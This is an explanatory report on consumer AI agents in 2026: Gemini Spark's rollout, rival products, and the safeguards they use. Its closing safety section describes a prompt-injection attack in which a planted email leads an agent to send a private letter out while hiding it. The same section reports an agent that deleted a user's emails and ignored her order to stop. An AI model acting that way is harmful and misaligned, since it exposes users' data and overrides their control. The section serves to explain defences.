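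The advantage is strongest in email and calendars, because many people already keep years of messages and appointments with Google and can let Spark use them by changing a setting. Chrome also helps. On 30 July, Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Spark could, with permission, use the accounts a person was logged in to.

Like its rivals, Google had to build and test each connection between its agent and an app, even when it owned the app. Google described Spark in May as "deeply integrated" with Slides, yet Spark couldn't edit a user's private presentations until 14 July. It gained access to Google Keep, a note-taking app, only at the end of June. The benefit of owning the apps was that Google didn't have to ask another company's permission to connect them.

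Android gave Google a smaller advantage at first. Later in the year, Google planned to add Android Halo, a display that would show an agent's progress at the top of the phone's screen. On Macs and iPhones, Spark is a third-party app, and Google does not control the operating system.

Google also has little power over websites that restrict AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, asked whether websites would let the agent complete its tasks. Steele reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's assistant from shopping on its site and that United Airlines had announced restrictions on AI agents. Amazon belongs to the council for Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, so companies that help write the rules for shopping agents can still block them.

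Critics saw the same integration as a weakness. Gizmodo called the big companies' agents "walled-garden offerings" and thought Spark depended heavily on Google's ecosystem. VentureBeat warned that people who divide their work between Google, Microsoft and Apple would get less from it. Woodward replied that Spark would be cross-platform, connecting to other companies' apps through MCP and running on the web, Android and iOS.

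His reply covers where people can use Spark but doesn't address how easily they can leave it. Skills are fairly portable, since they are text files that another agent could read. Schedules, permissions and whatever Spark has learned from a year of chats are harder to move. Someone who switches to Claude or ChatGPT can still connect Gmail, but would have to set up the rest again. Switching is easier than giving up an email address, though it gets harder as Spark becomes more useful. Business customers have somewhat more freedom, because Spark in Gemini Enterprise can connect to Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive.

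The more serious objection is that a single agent has access to so much. Other services send password-reset links by email, so an attacker who controls an agent with access to Gmail may be able to get into accounts that the user never connected. Gemini can also read more kinds of data than before. In September, *Gemini can now dig into your Google Wallet to analyze your spending* (Sood, 2026) reported that US users could let Gemini read their boarding passes and loyalty cards, and their bank transactions through the financial data company Plaid. Gemini couldn't make purchases or change the bank accounts through this connection.

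Google already stored most of this information, and it probably protects it better than a person running OpenClaw at home could. But Spark gives outsiders a new way to attack the mailbox, because a stranger's email can now reach software that can search the other messages and act on them. Willison hoped that Google had made the protections "bullet-proof". Otherwise, he thought, Spark could become a leading candidate for the AI agent equivalent of the Challenger disaster, the 1986 loss of a space shuttle after managers had grown used to warning signs.

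## Gemini Spark's rollout and performance, May to December 2026

Google released Spark to US subscribers of Google AI Ultra in late May 2026, a week after announcing it, as planned. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* described it as a beta that appeared on the web as a tab opposite "Chat". Mariner's users had paid $250 a month for Ultra, but Google added a $100 version of the plan the day it announced Spark. The $100 plan also included 20 terabytes of storage and YouTube Premium, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a repost of Google's notes.

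### Who could use it and what it cost

Over the next six months Google extended Spark to more countries and to cheaper plans:

| Date (2026) | New users | Lowest US price per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Ultra subscribers in the US | $100 |
| 17 June | Ultra subscribers in many other countries | $100 |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers in six more places, including India and Japan | $100 |
| 16 July | Google AI Pro subscribers in the US | $20 |
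| 30 July | Pro subscribers in over 160 more countries | $20 |
| 17 November | All adults in the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea | Free |

The change on 16 July probably mattered most for subscribers, because it cut the annual cost of access from $1,200 to $240. Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* listed Ultra at $100 to $200 a month by then, and described free users' continued wait as unfortunate.

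Google added features over the same months. Spark came to the Gemini app for Mac on 30 June and began to work with outside apps such as Instacart on 1 July. On 30 July it became able to use the Chrome browser on the user's own computer. In late August, Joshi (2026) announced in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* that people could also give Spark jobs by talking to Gemini Live, the app's spoken conversation mode.

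Subscribers outside the US got fewer features. Chrome browsing started only in the US, and Google (2026) listed Spark's connection to Google Photos as a benefit for US subscribers. In October, most third-party apps still worked only in English and in the US, though some were available in other English-speaking countries, Brazil and India, according to Releasebot. A Pro subscriber in Mexico could therefore have Spark sort email and edit spreadsheets, but probably not order groceries.

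### The places Google left out

In June Google did not offer Gemini Spark in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In July it lifted the restriction in six of these places but kept it in the EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland and the UK. People in those places could use the ordinary Gemini app, so the restriction applied to the agent specifically.

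Google gave no reason for the exclusions in its update log or on its help page. Privacy law may be the reason, since the EEA, Switzerland and the UK have similar rules on personal data and Spark reads a great deal of it. OpenAI also delayed Codex's memory and computer use in the EU and the UK, which suggests that the cause wasn't specific to Google. But privacy law doesn't explain why Nigeria is on the list and Brazil, which has a comparable law, isn't.

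The list doesn't seem to have changed since. All four places were still on Google's help page in late October, and none of them is among the six countries with free access. Five of those six had been on the June list, so being listed didn't mean that Google had no plans for a country.

### The October redesign

At first, people had to find Spark in the app's side menu. On 12 October, Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google had put two buttons just above the text box, "Chat" and "Task", with "Task" being Spark. A user would pick "Chat" to ask how to dispute a parking fine, or "Task" to have the agent find the ticket in their email and draft the appeal.

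The word "Spark" disappeared from the button, although a message in the app told users that Spark had moved there. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* that a "Scheduled" page replaced Spark's entry in the menu, and that chats and tasks now shared one history, which users could filter. Kerns found the new layout on Android and iPhones but not yet on the web. Almost two weeks later, Google's help page still told web users to click "Switch to Spark".

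Google had worked on this for at least two months. Android Authority's *Google could soon let you assign tasks to Spark* (2026) found an unfinished "Assign Task" option in early August. Selecting it would have cut off access to Gemini's other tools for the rest of the conversation. A September version had buttons marked "Chat" and "Assign".

The redesign addressed a weakness that had hurt ChatGPT Agent, whose potential users often didn't know it existed or what it was for. The name "Task" makes it clearer than "Spark" what to type. Google also brought skills, which had been part of Spark, into ordinary Gemini chats on 30 September, so people could save instructions for, say, formatting a weekly report without using the agent.

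### Free access and phone calls in November

On 17 November, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced free access to Spark in six countries. Weeks earlier, Google's help page still described Spark as "an experimental feature in early development".

Google limits how much computing each user's requests can use, including on the free plan, and sets higher limits on more expensive plans. In late October its help page listed no daily number of tasks, because a simple reminder uses much less of the allowance than a long search for flights. A free user who schedules several daily jobs therefore can't easily tell in advance how many will run.

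The free version runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but it is less clear which model runs paying subscribers' tasks. Spark started on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash to all users of the Gemini app in July. In October it gave Pro and Ultra subscribers Gemini 4 Argon, which it described as a model for taking complex tasks "from start to finish". The announcement was about the Gemini app in general and didn't mention Spark, though the description seems to suit an agent.

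In the US, Google also let the agent phone businesses, for example to find out which nearby garages have a certain tire in stock. Gemini shows the user its plan for the calls and waits for approval before dialing. It can call several garages at once if necessary. It tells whoever answers that it is an AI, and afterwards gives the user a summary and a full transcript. Businesses can refuse such calls. Rijo noted that calling isn't available in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

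The transcript lets the user check whether the garage really quoted $140 or Gemini misheard. Few users will read the transcripts of all five calls, but they can read the one for the garage they choose before driving there.

### What Google promised and what arrived

At the launch in May, Google said more abilities would follow. Gizmochina (2026) listed custom sub-agents, use of a local browser, and the ability to text and email Spark. Google had also promised access to files on the user's computer and connections to three outside services.

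| Promised feature | Arrived | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the user's computer | 30 June | Mac only |
| Canva, Instacart and OpenTable | 1 July | Mostly US and English |
| Control of the local browser | 30 July | US at first; the computer must stay awake |
| Texting the agent | 17 November | US phone number, eligible carrier, English |
| Emailing the agent | 17 November | US, English |
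| Custom sub-agents | Not in the release notes by 17 November | |

Google added access to local files in six weeks. Spark could then organise folders on a Mac and build documents from their contents, according to Google's release notes. Two weeks later, users could also give it tasks on the Mac from another device, so someone on a train could ask for a contract saved on their computer at home. Until then, this kind of remote access to files had been one of OpenClaw's attractions.

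Google released a Gemini app for Windows in September, but its description of the app mentions only chat, image generation and research, not Spark. In late October, the help page still listed only the web, the mobile app and the Mac app as places where Spark worked. Windows users could use Spark on the web and through Chrome, but they had to upload any file they wanted it to read.

Control of the local browser took ten weeks to arrive. Browser control matters because many errands happen on sites where the user already has an account. Coimbra and Dsilva give the example of Spark scheduling viewings of apartments the user has saved.

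The ability to text or email Spark took exactly 26 weeks to arrive. Google gave no reason for the wait. One likely difficulty is confirming that the sender owns the account, because texts and emails come from outside the signed-in app. To text Spark, users verify their phone number once. They can then send requests through Google Messages or iMessage and change a running job with a reply such as "make it Friday instead". OpenClaw's first version had offered something similar through WhatsApp almost exactly a year earlier.

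Users can forward a message from Gmail, Outlook or Apple Mail to gemini@google.com, and the agent replies only to them, with a link to review the result. This may be more useful than it sounds. Parents who want the dates from a school newsletter can forward it without letting the agent search the rest of their mail. They have to remember to forward it, though, which the scheduled digest doesn't require.

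Custom sub-agents are the clearest gap. A sub-agent handles part of a job for the main agent, such as checking hotel prices while the main agent plans the route. "Custom" presumably means users can define their own. In October Google let Mac users start a coding agent from the Gemini app and return to their chat while it worked, but Google designed that agent, and it only builds software. Users can also combine several skills in one request, but this gives more instructions to one agent and doesn't create sub-agents.

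In November, Google also let the agent make purchases. It can watch for a restock or a price drop and prepare the order, but the user must approve the payment, so a deal may end before the user responds.

### What reviewers found

Journalists who tried Spark were impressed by some of its work but noticed odd failures of judgement. The Verge's *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo* called the agent "shockingly good" at times but doubted that it was worth the money and the possible loss of privacy. Spark cost at least $100 a month at launch but was free in the US by November, so price is no longer an objection there. The privacy concern remains because the agent needs the same access to be useful.

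The reviewer based the tests on Google's stage demonstration, in which Woodward had Spark collect a team's recent successes and write them up in an email that sounded like him. According to AIChief, which reposted part of the review, the reviewer made the task harder by asking Spark for an email to his wife with their average monthly grocery spending in 2026.

This is a better test than Google's because the answer is a number that can be wrong. Suppose a couple spends $900 a month on groceries, $500 through a delivery service that emails receipts and $400 at a shop that prints them. An agent that searches only the mailbox could add up every emailed receipt correctly and still report $500. The resulting email would look complete, and the couple could discover the error only by checking their card statements. Since September, US users have been able to let Gemini read their bank transactions,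 which should make this mistake less likely.

Reece Rogers of Wired described a different kind of mistake in *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent Plans a Birthday Party*. Rogers gave Spark access to emails, documents and a calendar and had it plan the party, but the agent failed to recognise that Rogers's boyfriend was the most important person in the story. Rogers found this funny, and a human planner would be very unlikely to make the mistake. One possible explanation is that many people seldom email their partners, so an agent that judges relationships by the contents of a mailbox may rank a partner below less important contacts.

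Faulty clicking and losing track of long tasks held back earlier browser agents, but neither is the main cause of these two mistakes. Better models may help, but an agent can't count a paper receipt it has no access to. It could list the sources it used, or ask whether anyone in particular must attend.

TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome* was more enthusiastic, calling the agent perfect for "all the boring bits online". The reviewer found it much smoother after the Chrome update and wrote that it could keep browsing after the user closed Chrome. This is only partly true, because the remote browser that may take over can't get past a sign-in page without the user.

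Google's own examples from November are more ambitious. Steele reported that Woodward asked the agent to deal with a minivan's warning light, and it called two dealerships and found an appointment that fitted his calendar. He also had it look for the cause of an unusually high electricity bill and buy a phone charger at the best price. These were real errands, but Woodward, who heads the product, chose which ones to describe. Rijo reported that Google also acknowledged that the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

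A single reviewer's trial can reveal that an agent makes a certain kind of mistake, but it reveals little about how often. An agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would complete all the tasks in about one of every 20 five-task trials (0.55^5 = 0.05), so even a perfect result is compatible with a fairly unreliable agent. To rule out a success rate below 95% with the same confidence, the reviewer would need 59 successes in a row. The tasks would also have to resemble what ordinary users ask for, but reviewers tend to choose tasks that make a good story.

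Short trials also fail to test ongoing work, the main selling point of a "24/7" agent. The Verge's reviewer had received access only the week before. In a week, a monthly check of card statements runs at most once, and a reviewer can't learn whether a daily digest will still catch every deadline in its third month. Google has also changed the model and the browser since the first reviews, so those reviews don't fully describe the current agent. A more useful test would give Spark and its rivals the same 50 or 100 errands and repeat them every few months.

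Speed is similarly hard to judge. In July Google let Spark read several sources at once instead of one after another, and Android Authority's *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you* (2026) reported that the agent had become faster. If a task requires six web pages and each takes 20 seconds, reading them together cuts the time from two minutes to 20 seconds. But Google gave no measured times, and the change doesn't speed up a purchase in which each page depends on the previous one.

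### How many people use it

Google doesn't appear to have published user numbers for Spark. The figures that usually accompany news about it are for the whole Gemini app, which had 900 million monthly users in May and a reported one billion in August.

Those totals include people who open the app only to ask a question. They also include people who couldn't use the agent. Until November, that was everyone without a suitable subscription and everyone in the excluded countries. The growth of 100 million between May and August is also a poor measure of Spark's use, because Google sold the agent only to Ultra subscribers for most of that time.

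Sometimes only a tiny share of an app's users try its agent. ChatGPT Agent reached about 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users at its peak, which would be six million people in an app with a billion users. That figure isn't an estimate for Spark, which is now free and easier to find.

In November, Google said that free access was rolling out to "hundreds of millions of people". That figure counts everyone who can press the "Task" button, whether or not they have done so. Google does publish some figures about behaviour. Joshi, for instance, wrote that 63% of users talk to Gemini out loud. Google published no similar figure for Spark, which may mean that the number was still small, though it may also have seen no reason to help its competitors.

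The "Task" button has been next to the chat box since October, and many people will press it once out of curiosity, so even a published count of people who had used it could overstate regular use. The number of people whose scheduled tasks are still running after three months would be much more informative, especially if Google also reported how often they had to finish the job themselves.

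## What Google's rivals released from May to December 2026

When Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026, none of its rivals was selling the general public a complete personal agent that worked around the clock. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released one within the next five months. Meta's launched with a free version, ten weeks before Google offered one.

### Anthropic: Cowork in the cloud, then Duet

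In the spring, Claude Cowork could run only while the user's computer was awake. On 7 July, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions in its own cloud, first for Max subscribers. Scheduled tasks could then run with no device online, and users could start a job on a laptop and continue it on a phone. When Claude needs a decision, it sends the question to the user's phone, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*.

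The Decoder reported that Cowork's cloud sessions still needed the desktop app to read folders on the user's computer, control Chrome, or click and type in other programs. If a freelancer kept her invoices on her laptop, Cowork could search her email for late payers overnight, but it presumably couldn't check the invoices until the laptop was available, unless she had uploaded them.

The desktop app also gained its own browser. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* explains that this browser is separate from the user's own tabs and logins. A malicious page that Claude opens there can reach fewer accounts, but the user probably has to sign in to a site again before Claude can do a task there.

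On 25 August Anthropic merged Cowork's memory with that of ordinary Claude chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that Claude now saves facts during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. If someone mentions in a chat that a deadline has moved, Cowork can use the new date in its next task. Claude leaves health, beliefs and similar topics out of memory unless the user chooses to include them.

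Three weeks later, Anthropic began to merge Claude Cowork and chat, so that people could give Claude a long job from any conversation without choosing a mode first. Vonk (2026), in *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, declared out of date a table of Anthropic's agents and their uses that Vonk had published six weeks earlier. Each conversation has a permission setting, Auto or Manual, with Manual as the default (Vonk, 2026). Pro and Max subscribers got the merged version first. Enterprise customers followed on 23 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026).

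Cowork mostly acts on request or on a schedule. Anthropic's first agent that took more initiative was Claude Tag, released for offices in June. It joins a company's Slack channels, follows the conversation and can act on its own, as Quartz (2026) reported.

Anthropic brought this to individuals on 21 October with Claude Duet. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a separate app for professionals and small business owners "with more on their plates than they can track". Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps. It monitors those apps during the day, and messages the user only when something needs attention. It also accepts jobs, from scheduling a meeting to building a sales forecast. Duet is included in the Pro and Max plans at no extra cost and counts towards their usual limits. It opened as a research preview with a waitlist, for US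 subscribers only.

Anthropic says that Duet checks with users before it acts. It also says that a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, approves Duet's actions. The classifier probably approves routine steps, such as opening a calendar, and Duet asks the user about the rest. Another classifier checks each message for sensitive information before Duet sends it. This guards against leaks, which a spending limit can't prevent because an agent that reads and writes email can reveal a secret without buying anything.

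### OpenAI: ChatGPT Work and dots

OpenAI offered one agent to programmers and another to organisations in April, then released ChatGPT Work to a general audience on 9 July. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an agent for longer tasks that works across connected apps and files and produces documents, spreadsheets, presentations and reports. It can run on a schedule, respond to a trigger or watch for changes, and users can approve important actions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, every plan included it in the desktop app, while the web and mobile versions went to paying customers.

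OpenAI announced its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users give their dot a name and a shape, such as a fuzzy green frog. They can talk to it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it remembers the conversation when they switch.

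In one OpenAI demonstration, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner. It checks the calendar, suggests two meals with prices, and prepares the order once the user picks one. It waits for approval before placing the order.

OpenAI gives a dot read-only tools for the research it does on its own initiative. In the dinner example, the dot could look at the calendar and the menus but not order anything. An instruction planted on a restaurant's page could therefore distort the dot's suggestions but couldn't trigger a purchase at that stage. This is stronger protection than telling the model not to buy, because a model can fail to follow an instruction.

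Users can also write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, a dot must ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software. Keverenge, however, says users always change passwords themselves.

The cheapest OpenAI plan that includes a dot costs $100 a month, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Pro and Business Premium customers get one dot each, and OpenAI plans to sell more separately. Forlini reported that OpenAI also wants several dots to work as a team.

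Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can't use dots, and Google left out the same places when it released Spark. Forlini suggests strict data protection law may be the reason. However, OpenAI offers dots to Business Premium customers in every region where it sells ChatGPT. If the law is the obstacle, it must be easier to satisfy when the customer is a company.

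Much of this repackaged existing abilities. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's business products, said in the interview Сизов relays that people could already use the Codex app to do much of what dots do, though it took more effort. He recalled celebrating when his wife began leaving her computer on overnight so her agents could keep working.

Hoeijmakers (2026), a customer, describes a similar reaction in *ChatGPT Dots*. He read OpenAI's email about dots several times and struggled to find anything new, because he already used AI with his documents, calendar and correspondence. After a few days with a dot at his company, he began to see that he was handing over a continuing responsibility instead of starting a conversation each time. That was too short a trial to show whether the dot handled the responsibility well.

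When Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, joined OpenAI in February, he said he wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use. Dots also resemble that agent, though they require a $100 subscription. Keverenge's article doesn't mention Steinberger, so his influence on the design is a guess.

### Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse on 8 September. Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse*, claims that it was built to work for billions of people, but only adults in the US could use it at first (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). They can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a lower bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes suggestions without being asked. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

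Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, gives the prices as free, $20 and $100 a month, citing Axios. The agent runs on Muse Spark, which Meta calls its own most capable model. (The model has nothing to do with Google's Spark.)

Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in the cloud, which also holds the user's data. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel allows it. If a planted instruction led Muse to try to email a tax return to a stranger, Sentinel would still have to approve the message or ask the user. This works only if Sentinel catches what Muse missed, which is less likely if both read the same misleading text.

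Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Google's Spark offers less specific control, because it connects Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs as a single app. Muse also asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

The agent makes purchases through Link, Stripe's payment service, which gives it a single-use card number. Link covers lost and damaged goods and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, a free return helps the buyer more than a precise record of how the mistake happened.

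Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it also promised to keep conversations with Muse and the data on the user's virtual machine away from its ad systems. Constantin points out that this is a policy Meta could change, not a technical barrier. Meta planned a version for later in the year in which only the user would hold the key to the data. In the meantime, people can opt out of having Meta train its models on what they do with Muse.

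### The agents side by side

The table lists the main terms for each agent. The details for Copilot Tasks, Microsoft's consumer agent, are from its launch in February.

| Agent | Where it runs | What it can reach | What it does unprompted | Model | When it asks | US price per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark (now Tasks) | Google's cloud; Chrome and Mac files with permission | Google's apps, over 50 others, the web | Schedules and triggers | Gemini 4 Hydrogen in the free version | Before most messages, purchases and forms | Free, with higher limits on paid plans |
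| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's cloud; desktop app for local work | Connected apps, the web, local files | Scheduled tasks | Claude models | Manual approval by default | From $20 |
| Claude Duet | Presumably Anthropic's cloud | Connected apps | Morning brief, alerts | Claude Opus 5.5 | Before acting for the user; a classifier also checks | From $20, with a waitlist |
| OpenAI's dots | Own computer in the cloud | Over 4,000 apps, the web | Watches projects, suggests or takes next steps | GPT-6 Astra | Before sensitive actions, plus the user's own rules | From $100 |
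| Meta's Muse | Own virtual machine in the cloud | Apps the user connects, the web | Suggestions, follow-up on goals | Muse Spark | Before emails and purchases | Free, $20 or $100 |
| OpenClaw | User's computer or a rented server | Whatever the user connects | Scheduled jobs, signals from other services | User's choice | Depends on the setup | Free, plus the model |
| Copilot Tasks | Its own computer and browser | The web and the user's accounts | Watches for changes, such as hotel prices | — | Before spending or sending messages | Preview with a waitlist |

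### Have the products converged?

Spark, Cowork, dots and Muse have a similar basic design. They all run in the maker's cloud and keep working while the user is away. They also connect to other companies' apps, remember the user's preferences and stop for approval at some point. In the spring, Copilot Tasks was the only consumer product that came close to combining these features.

Google's rivals have also released smaller features similar to Google's. Google let US users connect their bank accounts to Gemini in September, and Anthropic released a similar feature, Personal Finance, on 5 November. Duet's morning summary resembles Google's Daily Brief from May.

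Embiricos compared the trend to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar features because they face similar conditions. The dates support him, since OpenAI announced dots exactly three weeks after Meta released Muse, too soon to have built them in response. The technical requirements also leave companies little choice. An agent that must work overnight needs a computer that stays on, and few people want to leave their own running. A company that instead runs thousands of agents in a data centre has to keep each one from reaching the others' data, which it can do by giving each user or task a separate virtual machine.

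OpenClaw is the main exception, since its users can run the whole harness at home and choose the model. But some rent a server to keep the agent always available, which makes their setup much like the others.

The companies differ much more in how they limit what their agents may do. Meta has a second agent guard the connection to the internet, while Anthropic relies partly on classifiers. OpenAI removes a dot's tools for changing anything while it does background research. A read-only tool can't send money even if the model is fooled, but this protection ends when a task needs more than reading. A classifier covers every kind of action but will misjudge some of them. Products that are advertised in the same way could therefore carry quite different risks.

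The companies also present their agents to users differently. Google put its agent behind a button beside the chat box. Anthropic removed the choice between chat and agent with Cowork, but five weeks later it also released Duet as a separate app. Meta has a separate app too, while OpenAI gives its agent a name and a face inside ChatGPT.

### What is known about their ability

The companies' claims about ability mostly concern their models, not the agents built on them. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5.5, which powers Duet, performs at the level of its larger Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. In its press release for Muse, Meta praised the Muse Spark model but gave no test results for the agent. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.6 Sol "as good or better" than competing models on the market.

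Altman also said that this model was 54% more token-efficient on coding jobs. That could mean it uses 54% fewer tokens or does 54% more work per token, so a job that took an older model 100,000 tokens might take 46,000 or about 65,000. Either saving would be valuable for an agent that runs all day, but coding jobs are a poor guide to how many tokens the model needs for errands such as rebooking a dentist appointment.

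Even a fair comparison of models wouldn't show how the agents rank, because how an agent uses its model can affect its results more than the choice between two good models. In Zhou and colleagues' desktop tests, the same model completed more than twice as many tasks through the screen as through typed commands. An agent's score also depends on which apps it can reach and how often it stops to ask the user a question. So dots aren't necessarily better at errands than Duet, even though dots run on a flagship model and Anthropic built Duet around a cheaper model than its best.

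A useful test would give each product the same accounts and tasks, with fixed limits on time and cost, and count how often the user had to step in. Duet's waitlist and the price of dots make such a test harder to arrange.

### How many people use them

Muse has the clearest usage figures. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, more than three million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than four million used it in some way.

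The larger number may be the better measure for this kind of product. Roughly a million people, a quarter of the total, used Muse in a given week without asking it for anything. Some may have opened the app once and closed it, but others may have read a suggestion or approved a step in an earlier job, which is how a proactive agent is supposed to work.

Downloads are a weaker measure. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. Muse passed ten million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done, but only 30% of users were still using the app after seven days. Thirty percent of 10.2 million is about 3.1 million people, close to Meta's internal count. The match is partly luck, because the app was still gaining users and people can also reach Muse through WhatsApp or the web.

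Meta spent heavily on advertising to attract this audience. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's own advertising spending in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. The number of people who stay once the advertising slows will be more informative than the current audience size. ChatGPT Agent also started with millions of weekly users and lost most of them within months.

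OpenAI has a far larger audience to draw on. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but most of them don't have a plan that includes a dot.

Anthropic described what people used Cowork for, but not how much they used it. According to The Decoder, running a business and creating content accounted for about half of its use in July, with jobs such as reconciling a quarter's spending or turning call transcripts into slides. Cowork therefore looked more like an office product than a household one, as it had in April.

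None of these figures is revenue from a personal agent. Subscriptions are not a good estimate either, because Anthropic includes Cowork and Duet in the same plans as chat and coding, and OpenAI sells dots as part of a larger package. Muse's revenue is easier to separate because Meta sells subscriptions for it and shows no ads in it, but the free version is probably enough for most people.

### Do mail and files matter more than the best model?

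Google's supporters often argue that its control of Gmail, Calendar and Drive will matter more than having the best model. One good reason to believe this is that people tend to keep their mailbox with the same company for years, while a lead in models is short. Anthropic announced eight model launches between 28 May and 7 October, about one every 19 days. Opus 5.5 arrived three weeks after Fable 5.1, a larger model, and largely matched its performance.

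Users can also lose access to the best model. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launching it, and restored it on 1 July. Anyone who had chosen an agent because it ran Fable 5 had to use another model for almost three weeks.

Google's rivals released document tools, which suggests they don't consider a model sufficient on its own. Anthropic launched its own documents and slides in September. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Space, where people and agents can edit the same document, spreadsheet or presentation. Forlini thought this could lead to a challenge to Google Workspace.

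But people who use Google's services can connect their email and calendars to a rival's agent, often in a few minutes. Because Google runs the email service, its own agent saves them some setup, and Google has more control over the connection.

Muse is the strongest evidence against the claim. Meta doesn't run the mailbox or office files of most of its users, so Muse has to request access to them. It still attracted millions of weekly users within weeks. Meta's advantages were a free product, a place in WhatsApp and heavy advertising. These are also forms of distribution, but they help Meta reach people without giving it access to their mail.

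Anthropic also succeeded with businesses without owning an email service or an office suite. In April it passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers. Many of those customers were probably paying for coding, which depends heavily on the quality of the model and hardly at all on access to email.

Microsoft has the mail and files of a large share of the world's offices, yet it brought in Anthropic's technology for Copilot Cowork, which suggests that access to that data wasn't enough on its own. Microsoft can also profit from agents made by other companies. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* includes plans to bring specialist dots for organisations to Agent 365, the service Microsoft's customers use to monitor their agents.

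The evidence doesn't support the strong form of the claim. Muse's early numbers suggest that price and reach matter more than existing access to users' email, at least for getting people to try an agent. The numbers are weak evidence about the effect of model quality, because Muse is free while the agent with OpenAI's flagship model costs at least $100 a month. Existing access may matter more later, when people decide which agent to keep. The best evidence would be how many Gmail users who try both Spark and a rival at the same price still use each one six months later.

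## Safety tests and failures of personal agents in 2026

A personal agent can be dangerous even when its model is aligned with the user's intentions. It reads private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send information out through email, web forms and purchases. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who plants text where the agent will read it doesn't need the user's password, because the agent is already signed in.

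A parent who gets a digest of school deadlines at 6:30 every weekday could lose private data to a planted email. A stranger sends a message that looks like a school notice but contains instructions for AI assistants. The agent's morning search finds it because it mentions the school. If the model treats the instructions as part of its task, it may look up something the parent never mentioned, such as a doctor's letter, and send it to the stranger. It then writes the usual digest, so the parent notices nothing. Google warns Spark users that planted text could lead the agent to post private information on a public website or send their Gmail messages to an outside service.

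If the scheduled task could send email only to the two parents, the letter would not reach anyone outside the family. If the agent also read only mail from the school's real addresses, it would probably never see the passage.

### OpenClaw's early problems

Shortly after OpenClaw came out as Clawdbot, the security firm Snyk warned that an agent able to run commands on its owner's machine was "one prompt injection away from disaster". *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes this as one of the earliest public warnings. OpenClaw had more than 220,000 installations by April, according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026). This figure counts the machines at risk and does not measure how many were attacked.

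*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an early failure that involved no attacker. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in a prompt, and the software did not enforce it. She needed a confirmation step built in code and a stop button that worked regardless of the model's output.

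It's hard to tell how common such accidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, including 622 about destructive actions. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified them. Most come from sites for programmers, such as GitHub, and the collection doesn't count the tasks that went well.

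OpenClaw add-ons, called skills, can be harmful because they can contain programs as well as written instructions, and these programs can run on the owner's computer without the model inspecting them. A user who installs a skill for tidying photos may therefore also install harmful code hidden in it. OpenClaw agents can also rewrite their own operating instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study from February 2026, the agents could change any file in their workspace, including those instructions.

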